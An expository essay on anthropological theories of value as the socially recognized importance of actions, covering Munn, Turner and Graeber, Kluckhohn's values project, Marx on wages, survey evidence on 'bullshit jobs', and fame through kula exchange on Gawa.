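# Value as the Importance of Actions: Munn, Turner and Graeber on Value Outside Individual Preferences

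## Three meanings of value, and the idea that value is a preference

Anthropologists who study value ask how people in a given society come to treat some things as important, desirable or worth doing. Nancy Munn, Terence Turner and David Graeber argued that value is the importance people's actions take on when other people recognize them, so it arises between people. The more familiar view, which most economists work with, is that value exists within each person as a preference, the order in which an individual ranks the things he or she might have or do. Because "value" has several meanings, writers can disagree about this without noticing.

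### Preference, utility and revealed preference

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as a shopper's ranking of spinach above broccoli. In modern economics, utility expresses that ranking in numbers. An economist assigns a number to each option so that u(spinach) > u(broccoli) exactly when the shopper prefers spinach. For a bare ranking, any numbers in the right order will do, so 2 and 1 carry the same information as 200 and 3. Economists who want the size of the gap to mean something need a richer scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised the tools for one.

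Economists who work with revealed preference infer a shopper's ranking of goods from what she buys, since they can observe her purchases but not her ranking. In *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*, Da Silva and Bonini (2026) define the approach as inferring preferences from choices rather than taking them as known in advance. If the shopper chooses spinach when she could also have afforded broccoli, she reveals a preference for spinach. If the broccoli had cost more than she had with her, the observer could not infer from the purchase how she ranks the two.

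All of this places value in the individual. The ranking belongs to the shopper, the numbers summarize it, and the purchase is evidence about her. The analysis would not change if every other customer left the shop. Her preferences can still involve other people, because they extend well beyond groceries. In the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, for example, a man named Marty may have preferred that Hillary Clinton win the presidency in 2008, or that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico. So a preference need not be selfish or concern anything its owner could buy, but it also does not require anyone else to recognize it.

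Economists once distinguished more sharply between what a thing is worth and what it costs. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that nothing is more useful than water, though it will buy almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use and will buy a great deal. In *Value*, Graeber (2005) writes that Smith and the political economists after him traced value to human labor and expected market prices to move around it. The economists who remade the discipline in the 1870s dropped that idea and came to treat value as a measure of desire. They explained that water has a low price because, where it is plentiful, a buyer will pay very little for one more unit. By the 1930s, economists had found that they could model consumers with ranked preferences alone. Graeber objects that economists now describe how consumers rank things without asking why consumers want them.

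He writes this history as a critic, and he makes the change sound more complete than it was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists who wanted to rid their field of measurable pleasure in the 1930s still treated preferences as real mental evaluations that guide what people do, rather than as patterns in sales records. Value was therefore still located in the individual, since a mental evaluation is as individual as a pleasure.

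Anthropologists had practical reasons to ask why people want what they want. In 1922 Bronislaw Malinowski reported that men in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, put far more work into their yam gardens than the harvest required, much of it to make the gardens look tidy. About three quarters of a man's crop then went to his chief and to the household of his sister or mother. An economist could say that such a gardener prefers prestige to leisure. Graeber (2002), in *Toward an Anthropological Theory of Value*, argues that prestige is an odd thing to list beside goods such as jars of spaghetti sauce, because it is an attitude in other people's minds. Adding it to the gardener's preferences may describe his choice correctly, but it does not explain how a tidy garden came to earn him prestige.

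### Three senses of one word

Graeber distinguishes three ways social theorists have used the word "value". In the sociological sense, the word is usually plural and means ideas about what is good, proper or desirable in human life, as when a politician praises family values. In the economic sense, it is usually singular and means how much people desire a thing, measured by what they would give up to get it, as in the market value of a house.

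The less familiar linguistic sense goes back to Ferdinand de Saussure, the Swiss founder of structural linguistics, whose students assembled *Course in General Linguistics* from lectures he gave in Geneva before the First World War. Saussure (1959) argued that a word gets its meaning, which he called its value, only from its contrast with the other words of the same language. He went as far as to write that in language "everything is opposition". The English word "red", for example, picks out the color that is not yellow, brown, pink and so on. Suppose another language has no word for brown, and its speakers use the same color word for tree trunks and blood. A translator may still write "red" for that word, but its value differs from that of the English one because it contrasts with a different set of words.

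Saussure compared words with coins. To know what a five-franc piece is worth, he wrote, one has to know that it will buy a certain amount of something different, such as bread, and how it compares with other coins. Graeber thinks the comparison fails where it matters most for a theory of value. Someone who remarks that a loaf costs five francs and a plate of steak and fries costs twenty is saying how much more the steak is worth, not only that the two are different. Contrast explains how people sort the world into categories, but people can understand the differences between things without wanting any of them.

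Graeber believed that these senses are related, but he acknowledged that whatever the meaning of a word, the meaning of life and the price of a refrigerator have in common may be too vague to be worth pointing out. Sometimes, however, the senses overlap in ordinary speech. In 1940 the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the word *cieng*, "home", among the Nuer, a people of what is now South Sudan. A speaker can use it for his house, his village, his district or, when talking to a foreigner, the whole of Nuer country. Which of these he means depends on the contrast he is drawing, as Saussure would expect. A Nuer also defends his home, so the scope of the word affects whom he counts as a friend or an enemy in a feud.

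### Kluckhohn's conceptions of the desirable

Clyde Kluckhohn, a Harvard anthropologist who had studied the Navajo since the 1930s, made the largest attempt to build an anthropology on the sociological sense of value. Kluckhohn (1951), in *Values and Value-Orientations*, defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences which of the available ways, means and ends of action people select. A person or a whole group may hold a value, sometimes without ever having put it into words. The word "desirable" is important because Kluckhohn distinguished what people think it right or proper to want from the "desired", which is whatever they happen to want. People in every society sometimes blame themselves for the gap between the two.

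Kluckhohn also illustrated the point with spinach and broccoli. A man who says he just likes spinach better has only a preference. If he defends his choice by citing vitamins and minerals, the choice expresses a value, because he now holds that it is justified. An observer who records only purchases will write down spinach in both cases and miss the difference that Kluckhohn cared about. Kluckhohn's churchgoer attends on Sunday although he would much rather start his golf game early. An economist may say that, all things considered, the man prefers church. Kluckhohn would not have denied this, but he wanted to keep the wish and the standard separate, because they conflict and a single ranking shows only which one the man followed.

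Kluckhohn held that an observer has to infer people's values from what they do and say, above all from signs of approval and disapproval, which range from open aggression to small changes of facial expression. The observer must also be able to put the value into words that the person can understand and then accept or reject. Kluckhohn therefore saw values as more than preferences, but still as ideas that people carry with them. He expected society to punish those who ignored its values, but his definition did not include recognition by others.

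From 1949 to 1954, Kluckhohn tried to make the comparison of values scientific. He chose the Ramah area of western New Mexico, called "Rimrock" in the project's publications, where Navajo, Zuñi, Mormon, Texan and Mexican American communities lived side by side. The area appealed to him because so much else was the same for all five. Gilkeson (2009), in *Clyde Kluckhohn and the New Anthropology*, explains that the groups had adapted to the same environment and felt the same influences from the wider American culture, and that all but the Texans, who arrived in the 1930s, had dealt with one another for two generations. If they still acted differently, values were a plausible reason. One of Kluckhohn's examples was drought, which every community faced and coped with in its own way, although he granted that equipment and capital also played a part.

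Graeber describes the project as sending five students, one to each community, while Kluckhohn led a seminar at Harvard. Gilkeson counts some forty researchers from ten institutions and seven disciplines, with $200,000 from the Rockefeller Foundation. They produced more than sixty books and articles, including *People of Rimrock*, edited by Vogt and Albert (1966), but did not develop the unified theory of values and common set of methods for studying them that Kluckhohn had wanted most.

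Graeber argues that the trouble arose when the researchers moved from describing values to comparing them. A fieldworker could learn what the Navajo meant by "harmony" and what the Texans meant by "success", but each idea made sense within its own setting, and there was no obvious way to compare them. Kluckhohn therefore added what he called value orientations, a set of basic questions that he thought every culture must answer. Are human beings good or evil? Should people live in harmony with nature, master it or submit to it? Do they owe their first loyalty to themselves, to a group or to other individuals? Answers to such questions are easy to compare, but the researchers could not connect them to everyday matters, such as why people would rather grow potatoes than rice or whom they like to marry.

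Graeber traces this to the lack of a theory of structure. Kluckhohn wanted to compare systems of ideas but had no model of how ideas fit together into a system. Nor could he show to his own satisfaction how ideas move people to act. In his last years he turned to linguistics, and Gilkeson reports that he was still searching for basic units of culture, comparable to the sounds of a language, when he died in 1960. The two accounts agree on the outcome, but Graeber's statement that the project had no intellectual successors is too strong. Florence Kluckhohn, a sociologist who had worked on the orientations, published a version of the scheme with Fred Strodtbeck in 1961, and the encyclopedia article *Values Theory and Research* treats it as anthropology's classic conception of values. The project's questions outlived it, although nobody had connected them to people's everyday activities.

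### Value as the importance of actions

Munn, Turner and Graeber began from what people do. Graeber's short definition of value is "the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves", and he adds that they normally do so through some socially recognized form. A university diploma is one such form. A student spends several years reading, writing and sitting examinations, and the diploma is the form in which her teachers, family and future employers recognize these actions. Through it, she can also see her years of study as important.

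Importance in this definition is comparative, because the time and energy people put into what they consider most important could have gone to something else. People can compare some things more precisely than others. Graeber (2013), in *It is value that brings universes into being*, distinguishes money, which lets people state exactly how many units of one thing equal another, from things they can only rank as higher or lower. For unique things, such as an heirloom or an artist's sensibility, people can say only whether someone has them.

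Graeber used "actions" to mean much more than paid work. Cooking a meal, raising a child, making a friend and keeping a promise all take effort and thought, and they all make or maintain something, very often a relationship. In his view, an object has value because of the actions that people have put into it or that it stands for. He admitted that defining actions so broadly makes value hard to measure. Nobody can count the creative effort that has gone into a friendship or an heirloom, and even a careful outsider can only estimate it very roughly, while a shopper's ranking of two vegetables is far easier to establish.

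The form that people recognize may be an object, a title or a performance, all of which can be called "tokens of value". Recognition implies an audience, meaning the people whose judgment matters to the person acting. In this, the theory differs from the account of the shopper, who would still prefer spinach to broccoli if no one else were in the shop. A diploma that no employer, colleague or relative had heard of would still record the student's work, but it could hardly make that work important in the way she had hoped.

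Graeber qualified the point in two ways. First, following Munn, he held that recognition acknowledges a value that already exists as potential in what a person has done, rather than creating it from nothing. Second, he allowed that the larger whole in which an action counts may exist mainly in the actor's imagination, as when a poet writes for readers who are not yet born. This brings the theory closer to the individual mind than its slogan suggests, because an imagined audience is hard to distinguish from a fact about the person imagining it.

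A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from data such as their choices, ratings and remarks. The data it needs depends on what value is. If value is a ranking that each person holds, records of individual choices are the natural data. But if value is the importance that others recognize in a person's actions, the system must also learn who recognizes it and in what form.

Graeber trained at the University of Chicago in the late 1980s and early 1990s. As he remembered it, Munn and Turner were the leading theorists of value there, and students called them "the value people" to distinguish them from the structuralists around Marshall Sahlins and Valerio Valeri. Munn had worked on Gawa, a small island off New Guinea, and drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Turner had worked with the Kayapo of central Brazil and drew on Marx. Many of Turner's most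 important papers on value were unpublished at the time and circulated as manuscripts, in several drafts and in notoriously difficult prose. Graeber wrote his book partly to make these arguments public. He expected angry replies from the people whose views he had summarized, but none came. Most readers therefore know the theory through Graeber's account, which he called his own idiosyncratic version of Turner's approach. Like Turner, he began with Marx on wage labor.

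## Wages, money and unpaid work

Readers often confuse Karl Marx's labor theory of value with that of the earlier economist David Ricardo. Ricardo held that a thing's value depends on the hours of work that went into it, including the work of producing and transporting its materials. Graeber (2005), in *Value as the Importance of Actions*, explains that Marx started from the sale of people's capacity to work, which he thought peculiar to capitalism. An employer who pays a carpenter by the hour buys that capacity and decides how she uses it during those hours. Once most people sell their capacity to work, clocks, time cards and pay scales reduce very different activities to hours. It then makes sense to ask what share of all the hours worked in the economy went into tables. Marx counted only the time a job takes at the normal pace, so a slow carpenter does not make a more valuable table.

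Graeber suggests that "value" in this argument means something close to "importance". He imagines a pie chart of the American economy in which health care takes 19 percent of GDP, the car industry 16 percent and the fine arts 0.2 percent. The chart roughly shows how much each matters to Americans as a society. Marx, as Graeber reads him, would redraw it with shares of labor. The value of a single car is then the tiny fraction of everyone's creative energy that went into making it. The carpenter could not find the value of her table in this sense by examining the table or consulting her own wishes, because that value depends on what everyone else is doing.

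### Money as measure, medium and end

Economists in Marx's day, as now, described money as a measure and a medium of value. A shopper uses it as a measure when she works out that a table costs as much as four chairs, which she can do without having any money. She uses it as a medium when she buys the table. In both cases money is a tool for getting something else. Marx drew attention to a further role, in which money is the end that people pursue. A carpenter will spend most of her pay on rent and food, so over the month money is still a means for her. During the working week, however, she makes tables to get the paycheck, so money is the end.

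A carpenter makes tables for strangers and receives a sum of money, which puts her week of work on the same scale as everybody else's. Graeber explains this by combining two ideas of meaning. In the first, an act means what the person intended by it, and the wage sums up a week of intentions. In the second, which Saussure applied to words, meaning comes from contrast. Nine hundred dollars means something to the carpenter partly because a colleague earned seven hundred and a surgeon several thousand. In Graeber's words, her actions take on meaning "by being incorporated into a larger social whole", and in a market money is the token through which this happens.

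The wage also helps bring about the work it represents. The carpenter makes tables to collect her pay, which represents the value of making them. In his 2013 essay, Graeber describes the same circularity outside the market, where people study to obtain certificates that represent learning and behave honorably to obtain tokens of honor. Turner thought something similar happens in every system of value, including those whose tokens are names or ways of speaking.

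An economist could say more briefly that the carpenter prefers nine hundred dollars and a week of work to a week of leisure and no pay. Graeber's claim goes further because it is about how she understands her work. He takes it from Marx rather than from interviews with workers, and it probably isn't true of everyone. Someone who hates her job and needs money for rent may see nothing of herself in her pay.

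### Production, circulation and realization

Marx distinguished production, circulation and realization, and Turner and Graeber adapted these terms to value in general. Suppose factory workers produce a futon. Wholesalers and retailers then pass it along, which is circulation. A household then buys it and uses it. Graeber calls this last step realization, because the futon now gives someone pleasure, serves a purpose or adds to its owner's standing.

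Graeber departs here from the usual Marxist emphasis on the sale. Elson (1979), in *The Value Theory of Labour*, stresses that under capitalism an employer must sell the product for money before he can gain from the surplus labor in it. Graeber's version has the advantage of also applying where nobody sells anything. In the general theory, production is the work that creates potential value, and realization is the public moment when other people recognize that value.

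Graeber takes his definition of circulation from the anthropologist Jane Fajans, who separated it from exchange. Exchange passes property from one person to another, while circulation passes on a valued quality, whether or not any property moves with it. The two usually happen together in a shop, but gossip can spread a reputation without anyone handing anything over. The owner of an heirloom may realize its value by giving it away, by displaying it at a ritual, or even by hiding it and making sure others know.

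Turner also took a broad view of production. In *The German Ideology*, Marx and Friedrich Engels had written that people who make things to meet their needs also create new needs, new people and relations of cooperation. A carpenter making a table also helps to keep a workshop going and turns herself into a certain kind of person, a carpenter. The table may create a need for chairs. She is likely to think only about the table while she works, and Turner believed that much of social life escapes people's attention for this reason.

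In Turner's view, what people count as production depends on which needs they treat as most important. Andueza (2020), in *Value, (use) values, and the ecologies of capital*, quotes his argument that capitalism as a system has one overriding need, the continual expansion of capital, and that this need determines which activities count as productive. By this standard, a cook is productive when she makes soup in a restaurant but not when she makes the same soup for her children.

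### Fetishism

Marx used "fetishism" for the mistake of attributing people's powers to the objects they make. A shopper sees a futon but not the people who designed, sewed and transported it, so its usefulness looks like a property of the futon itself. When the object is a token of value, the mistake is to treat the token as the source of the value it represents. Money makes this mistake common. Newspapers report that money is fleeing a country or that gold has had a good week, as if money and gold acted without people buying and selling them.

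Turner explained the mistake using the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how young children confuse their own view of the world with the world itself. A very young child thinks a ball stops existing when it rolls out of sight. Adults know the ball still exists, but to understand the price of gold in the same way, they would have to coordinate the points of view of everyone who mines, sells and buys it. Nobody can do this for long, and most people go back to describing what they see from their own point of view.

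Graeber adds that something similar happens in the workplace. An employer hires people who can already walk, read, count and follow instructions. Parents and teachers spent years producing these abilities, but the employer does not see that work. Workers therefore come to look like goods, as hours of labor for hire, much as goods seem to have human powers at home.

He does not think fetishism is simply an error. Someone who says that money makes people work is right about most working weeks, including the carpenter's. But she may overlook that money has this power only because a great many other people will also work for it.

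### Value where people sell their labor, values where they do not

Graeber uses the division between home and workplace to explain why English speakers use "value" and "values" so differently. People speak of "value" in the singular where they buy and sell labor, because money measures every product and every hour of work in the same units, and they speak of "values" where labor is unpaid. The most common unpaid labor in industrial societies is housework and childcare, and the values that politicians invoke most often are "family values". He argues that art, religion and politics follow the same pattern.

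Parents receive no wage to represent the value of twenty years of cooking, washing and comforting. Graeber suggests that people imagine this value as love or, more concretely, as the prospect of playing with their grandchildren one day. Nobody can add up such rewards or convert them into other kinds of reward. Some people neglect their families for art, and may or may not regret it. But nobody could calculate how much neglect a good painting justifies, and most of these people would find the idea of such a calculation offensive.

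Despite this division, money affects who can pursue values. In the preface to the 2005 edition of his chapter, Graeber points out that Americans who want careers in art, charity or journalism often have to work unpaid for the first year or two. Most young people from poor families cannot afford this, so they have little access to jobs in which they could pursue something other than money. He also cites the anthropologist Catherine Lutz, who studied American military bases abroad and found that soldiers there gave local people free medical care. The care had almost no effect on local opinion of the bases, but the soldiers told her it was what their job was really about. Graeber concludes that people compete for the chance to act unselfishly, and that critics are wrong to treat unselfishness as merely a strategy for getting something else.

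The line between value and values is less clear than Graeber makes it. Some families pay nannies and cleaners by the hour for work that other families do unpaid. A nanny and the parents who pay her can still care about kindness and trust, and Graeber grants that people speak of loyalty and integrity at work. The phrase "family values" is also weaker evidence than he suggests. In American politics it has had at least as much to do with marriage and sexuality as with housework, and his own example from the 2004 election is the campaign against gay marriage.

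His claim is more convincing if it concerns the form of recognition people receive rather than the kind of work they do. The nanny can use her pay to say exactly how much more one family values her time than another does, but she has no such way to compare any affection she also receives from a child.

### Whether labor has to explain prices

A standard objection among economists to theories that tie value to labor is that these theories predict the wrong prices. Suppose two workshops each pay $100 in wages for the same number of hours, but the first uses $100 of materials and the second uses $300. If prices were proportional to the labor in the goods, each workshop would make the same profit, say $50. The first would earn 25 percent on its costs and the second only 12.5 percent. Investors would move their money from the second to the first until the two rates were equal, at about 17 percent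 if total profit stayed the same. The second workshop's goods would then sell for more than they would if prices depended only on labor, and the first's for less. Marx tried to solve this difficulty, which economists call the transformation problem, in the third volume of *Capital*, but most economists think he failed.

Graeber replied in 2013 that Marx wanted to know why people who remake their world together every day end up with one that few of them like and none of them feels able to control. In his reading, Marx's theory was never an attempt to show how units of labor determine the prices of particular goods. Graeber had already written in his book that a theory of prices is useful to people who operate in a market, while Marx was writing for people who wanted to overthrow it. He credits this reading largely to Turner, who had drawn in part on Elson. Elson had warned that readers who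 treat Marx's theory as a proof of exploitation tend to make value just another name for labor time.

The reply succeeds as a defense of the action-centered theory. The argument about the carpenter's wage depends only on her working for money and on the money putting her work on a common scale with other people's. Both can be true whatever determines the price of a table, so her tables need not sell in proportion to her hours.

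The reply goes too far as an account of Marx. Graeber says in a note that Marx clearly did not propose a "law of value", but the anthropologist Don Kalb explains in *No Outside?* that Marx used the phrase for a tendency of capitalism, in which competition between firms keeps forcing productivity up and puts pressure on workers, whatever anyone intends. Kalb complains that Graeber drops capital and labor and ends up with money and prices after all. He overstates this, since wages and housework are central to Graeber's argument, but the pie chart supports him because shares of GDP are shares of spending, which depends on prices.

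The defense also limits what Graeber can explain about economic value. In the same essay, he writes that the value of any good on the market comes down to the share of paid labor invested in producing it. If this share does not determine the price, he has not explained why a refrigerator costs what it does. Economists can still explain the price by costs, competition and what buyers are willing to pay.

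### Jobs that people call useless

Graeber came to believe that many well-paid people are not confident that their work matters, though they should be if workers see the importance of what they do in their wages. In a 2013 essay and a 2018 book, he described "bullshit jobs", paid jobs so pointless, unnecessary or harmful that even the people who hold them cannot justify them, though they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. His examples included corporate lawyers, lobbyists, marketing staff and management consultants. He contrasted them with cleaners, nurses, bus drivers and refuse collectors, whom everyone would miss at once, and argued that the more useful a job is, the less it tends to pay.

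Graeber attributed pointless jobs to what he called managerial feudalism. He argued that firms that profit from finance rather than from making things can afford to keep subordinates who add to their managers' power and prestige, and that those subordinates want assistants of their own. In his theory of value, a large staff would be one of an executive's tokens of value.

Graeber thought workers were the best judges of whether their jobs were useful, so surveys can test his claims. He relied mainly on a YouGov poll of British workers. Other researchers have since used larger surveys. Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Socially Useless Jobs*, analyzed an international survey of attitudes to work. Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'*, used the European Working Conditions Surveys, and Walo (2023), in *'Bullshit' After All?*, used the American equivalent. The answers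 compared here all date from 2015, so they can't show how people have come to see their jobs since.

| Study | What people answered | Who answered | Share who called their job useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Whether their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world | British workers | 37% said no; 13% did not know |
| Dur and van Lent | Whether they agree that "My job is useful to society" | More than 27,000 workers in 37 countries | 8% disagreed; 17% neither agreed nor disagreed |
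| Soffia and colleagues | How often they have "the feeling of doing useful work" | 29,784 employees in 28 EU countries | 4.8% said rarely or never |
| Walo | How often they feel that they do useful work and have a positive impact on community and society | More than 1,800 US workers | 19% said rarely or never |

The American question and percentage appear in *Many people feel they work in pointless, meaningless jobs, research confirms* (2023), and the sample size appears in HealthDay's *About 1 worker in 5 feels their job makes no difference*. Graeber also cited a Dutch survey by the human resources firm Schouten & Nelissen, in which 40 percent of workers did not find their jobs meaningful. Soffia and colleagues could learn very little about how the firm conducted the survey.

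Most of the spread must come from how the researchers asked, because the figures differ almost as much within one country. In Britain, 37 percent gave YouGov a negative answer, while 10 percent of British workers disagreed that their job was useful to society. In the European survey, 5.6 percent of workers in Britain and Ireland said they rarely or never felt useful. YouGov's question set a very high standard, since a hairdresser may doubt that she contributes anything to the world and still be sure that her customers need her.

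The answer options also affected the results. Dur and van Lent's respondents could choose a middle position, and 17 percent did. Soffia and colleagues counted people who "sometimes" felt useful as having useful jobs, which helps explain why their figure is the lowest. Interviewers also questioned these respondents at home, where some may have been reluctant to call their work useless.

The wording of the survey questions also matters for the action-centered theory, because it changes the audience workers have in mind. YouGov asked about the world, Dur and van Lent about society, and Walo partly about the community, while Soffia and colleagues did not specify whom the work should be useful to. A carpenter may be important to her customers but not to the world, so she could truthfully answer the surveys differently.

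Graeber's own estimates were higher than all of these. He suggested that 37 percent of the remaining jobs might exist only to support the pointless ones, as when someone cleans the offices of a useless firm, and concluded that more than half of all work was unnecessary. Soffia and colleagues object that he had abandoned his rule of accepting workers' own judgments of whether their jobs are useful. They also found no sign of the rapid increase he had predicted. The European share fell from 7.2 percent in 2005 to 5.5 percent in 2010 and 4.8 percent in 2015. In the international data, Dur and van Lent found 6 percent in 1989, 10 percent in 1997, 6 percent in 2005 and 8 percent in 2015, with higher shares during recessions.

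### Which occupations fit the prediction

Graeber was right about several occupations he considered useful. In Europe, 1.7 percent of teachers and 1 percent of health professionals rarely or never felt useful. Dur and van Lent found shares at or near zero for firefighters, police officers, health workers and teachers. Graeber was also partly right about sales, marketing and finance. In the international survey, more than 14 percent of finance managers and of sales, marketing and public relations professionals considered their jobs socially useless.

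Many of his other predictions failed. In Europe, 1.9 percent of business and administration professionals rarely or never felt useful, compared with 8.1 percent of cleaners, 9.7 percent of refuse workers and others in elementary jobs, and 15.2 percent of laborers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport. The figure for legal, social and cultural professionals was only 1.3 percent, though this category is too broad to show what corporate lawyers think. Dur and van Lent found that managers were no more likely than other workers to call their jobs useless. No occupation had a majority who considered their work useless.

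Walo reached a result more favorable to Graeber by asking a narrower question. He compared American workers with equally routine jobs, equal autonomy and equally good management. Those in the occupations Graeber had called useless were significantly more likely to agree that their jobs were useless. Law was the only one of these occupations for which Walo found no significant effect.

Walo's result is compatible with the European ranking. Laborers may often feel useless because their work is monotonous and their managers treat them badly, while some marketing staff feel useless despite good conditions. His comparison removes the effect of working conditions, which makes the second pattern visible. He did not conclude that Graeber had explained everything, because poor working conditions can also make work seem pointless when it is not, as he said in a statement from the University of Zurich.

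### Pay and the feeling of being useful

These results count against Graeber's view that more useful work is generally paid less, at least when workers judge usefulness themselves. In Europe, people in some of the worst-paid occupations were the most likely to see their work as useless, and chief executives and senior officials were among the least likely. In the YouGov poll, manual workers also gave negative answers more often than managers and professionals did. Soffia and colleagues offer an explanation from Marx's early writings on alienation, his term for what happens to people who have no control over their own work. They suggest that people come to see their work as useless when they cannot use and develop their abilities, or when others at work fail to recognize them. Dur and van Lent found no link between management quality and useless jobs across countries, but they could compare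 only the manufacturing sectors of fourteen countries.

Care work is an important exception. Only 1.9 percent of European personal care workers, who are generally poorly paid, said they rarely or never felt useful, the same share as among business and administration professionals. As Graeber claimed, these workers' pay does not match how important they feel their work is. Their work is also the paid work most like what parents do unpaid at home.

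Money also does not seem to make up for a job that feels useless. In Dur and van Lent's 2015 data, 77 percent of workers said it was important to them to have a job that was useful to society. Those among them who thought their own job useless scored about half a point lower on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction. This gap hardly changed when Dur and van Lent took wages into account, which suggests that employers do not pay extra for useless jobs. Economists would expect them to if workers dislike such jobs, as employers may for dangerous ones. The gap was about half as large among workers who did not mind whether their job was useful.

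Soffia and colleagues found a similar difference in psychological wellbeing. British workers who felt their work was useless scored 49 on average on a World Health Organization wellbeing index, against 65 for those who felt it was useful. Burchell said in a University of Cambridge statement that Graeber had been very wrong about how common useless jobs are, but right to connect people's view of their jobs with their wellbeing. The surveys cannot show whether feeling that one's work is useless lowers wellbeing, since people who are already depressed may judge their work more harshly.

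## Gawa: how giving food and shells becomes fame

The carpenter in Marx's argument can see the importance of her work in her pay. Men on Gawa, a small island off the southeast coast of mainland Papua New Guinea, saw the importance of their actions in their fame, which they won by giving things away. Nancy Munn began fieldwork there in the 1970s. She published an article about Gawan canoes in 1977 and a chapter on Gawan exchange in 1983. In her book *The Fame of Gawa* (1986), she argued that becoming famous on other islands was how Gawans showed that their community was viable at home.

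A few hundred people lived on Gawa at the time, and they grew most of their food. They traced descent through their mothers, and nobody inherited the right to command others. Graeber, following Munn, calls the community both highly egalitarian and highly individualistic, and notes that the two principles conflict. A man who wanted strangers on distant islands to know his name needed other people's food, labor and goodwill, but could not order anyone to provide them.

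### The kula

Gawans sought fame mainly through the kula, an exchange of shell ornaments among islands that lie in a rough ring several hundred kilometers around. The ornaments are armshells, which craftsmen cut from large cone shells, and necklaces of small red shell disks. People seldom wear them. A man can exchange an armshell only for a necklace, and vice versa, so necklaces travel clockwise around the ring and armshells counterclockwise. Graeber reverses these directions. Gawans get necklaces from Iwa and Kitava, to the west, and pass them east. They get armshells from the direction of Muyuw, to the east, and pass them west.

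Men do most of the exchanging, but not all of them have the same chance of getting the best shells. Mosko reports in *Baloma*, based on fieldwork since 2006, that hereditary chiefs control these shells in the Trobriand Islands, west of Gawa. On most other kula islands, any competent man with a hard-working wife can compete for them. His wife shares in the fame, which depends partly on how well the couple feed his exchange partners.

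A kula man has partners on the islands to either side of his own. Malinowski reported that these partnerships normally last for life and that a visitor usually comes to receive shells rather than bring them. If a host gives his visitor an armshell, the visitor gives him a necklace when the host visits in turn, perhaps a year later. They do not bargain. The man who owes a return decides which shell to give, and his partner can complain about a poor one but cannot force him to give a better one.

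Each partner has other partners farther on, so the partnerships form paths. Men on the same path may never meet, though they all depend on one another to keep good shells moving along it. A man from another path may use food and gifts to court someone who has already promised a fine armshell to a partner. If the holder diverts the shell, he may gain a new partner, but he will anger the men waiting for it on the old path.

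According to Malinowski, a man should not keep a shell for more than a year or two, and a shell takes two to ten years to travel around the ring. A man who gives away a famous armshell may therefore wait most of a decade to hold it again, if he ever does.

Shells also differ greatly in rank. The lowest are ordinary shells without names. Above them are rarer shells, with only a handful of each variety, and the highest are unique heirlooms whose names and histories everyone in the kula should know. Graeber contrasts these heirlooms with money. A dollar bill is worth a dollar whoever had it last, but much of a great armshell's worth comes from its history, which is largely a list of the men who have held it.

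### From a yam garden to a famous name

Munn called the reach of an act across people, places and time "intersubjective spacetime". It is intersubjective because an act can extend beyond the person who performs it only through what others come to owe, expect and remember. A simplified example, starting from a garden, shows how a Gawan could extend this reach.

Suppose a Gawan couple grow a crop of yams. The work takes most of a year, but so far it affects only their own household, on one plot of land. The yams will rot within months, and nobody will remember any particular yam.

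If the couple eat as much as they can, the food affects only two people in one house until the next morning. Gawans say that people who eat too much just lie down and sleep. In Munn's terms, the couple's spacetime has contracted, because while asleep they do nothing that involves anyone else.

They could instead feed some of the yams to a visitor from Muyuw. He eats them just as quickly, but the meal connects two households on islands a sea voyage apart, at least until he has returned the hospitality. It also gives him a reason to think of the couple when he next has a good armshell to give away. If he gives it to them, Munn would say that the couple are getting back the value of having given food, rather than payment for the yams, which were only the medium of that value.

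Gawans also give food to relatives on the island. A man regularly sends some to his married sister, and her husband occasionally gives him something more substantial, such as a minor kula shell or a painted canoe. Canoes depend on gardens too, because the men who fell a large tree and shape it over many months have to be fed. A finished canoe can carry a crew to the islands on either side of Gawa for years.

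The man who receives the canoe can pass it on. Gawans sent canoes to partners overseas and eventually received shells in return. A canoe that passed from one partner to the next could end up with people its builders had never met. The man gave his sister food that would have rotted within months, but through the canoe his gifts now reach people several islands away for as long as it lasts.

Earlier anthropologists would have assigned food and shells to separate "spheres of exchange" and asked how a man got from one sphere into another. Munn wrote of levels of value instead. Graeber thinks the change matters because people create these levels by acting. A man who feeds a visitor helps create the level of overseas exchange, which would not exist if Gawans stopped feeding visitors, building canoes and sailing.

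Now suppose the man wants a well-known armshell that his partner on Muyuw is holding. He sails there with gifts. Before he lands, he washes, decorates himself and recites magic to make himself hard to refuse. If this works, he takes the armshell home, keeps it for about a year and gives it to a partner from Kitava. He has dealt with two men on two other islands over a year or two. But the Kitavan will pass the armshell to someone in the Trobriands, who will pass it to someone farther south, and the Gawan's name will go with it as part of its history. His gift can affect people all around the ring for as long as the shell stays in the kula.

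While the armshell is in the man's house, only his neighbors and visitors connect it with him. He realizes its value by giving it away, and his name then circulates even among people who never exchange anything with him.

Years later, on the far side of the ring, someone shows the armshell to a guest and names the men who have held it. The guest has never been to Gawa, and the man he is hearing about may be dead. Graeber describes a person as having fame when others, including people he has never met, consider his name important and his actions significant. Even if Gawan men simply wanted fame, it existed only in other people's talk and memory.

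By Munn's measure, an act has more value the more people it affects, the farther away they live and the longer the effect lasts. Eating the yams affects only the couple, for one night, while feeding them to the visitor affects people on two islands for a year or more. Giving the armshell affects more people, farther away and for longer than either.

The measure ranks these acts easily because each one reaches everyone the previous one did and more people besides. But it does not produce a number, so it is unclear how a Gawan would compare a man who once held a celebrated necklace with a man who has passed on forty ordinary armshells and fed hundreds of guests. Mosko lists the number of shells, their rank, the power of a man's magic and his reputation for hospitality as separate grounds for fame, and gives no rule for weighing one against another. The carpenter can easily compare her pay with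 a surgeon's because both are amounts of money.

A man's fame also depends on people he does not control. Mosko credits Frederick Damon, an anthropologist who worked on Muyuw, with showing that a man's name rises and falls as the shells he has handled pass among other men. If a partner three islands away loses or diverts an armshell, the Gawan who gave it can do very little about it. Graeber often describes spacetime as something people control, but "influence" would be more accurate because so much depends on others.

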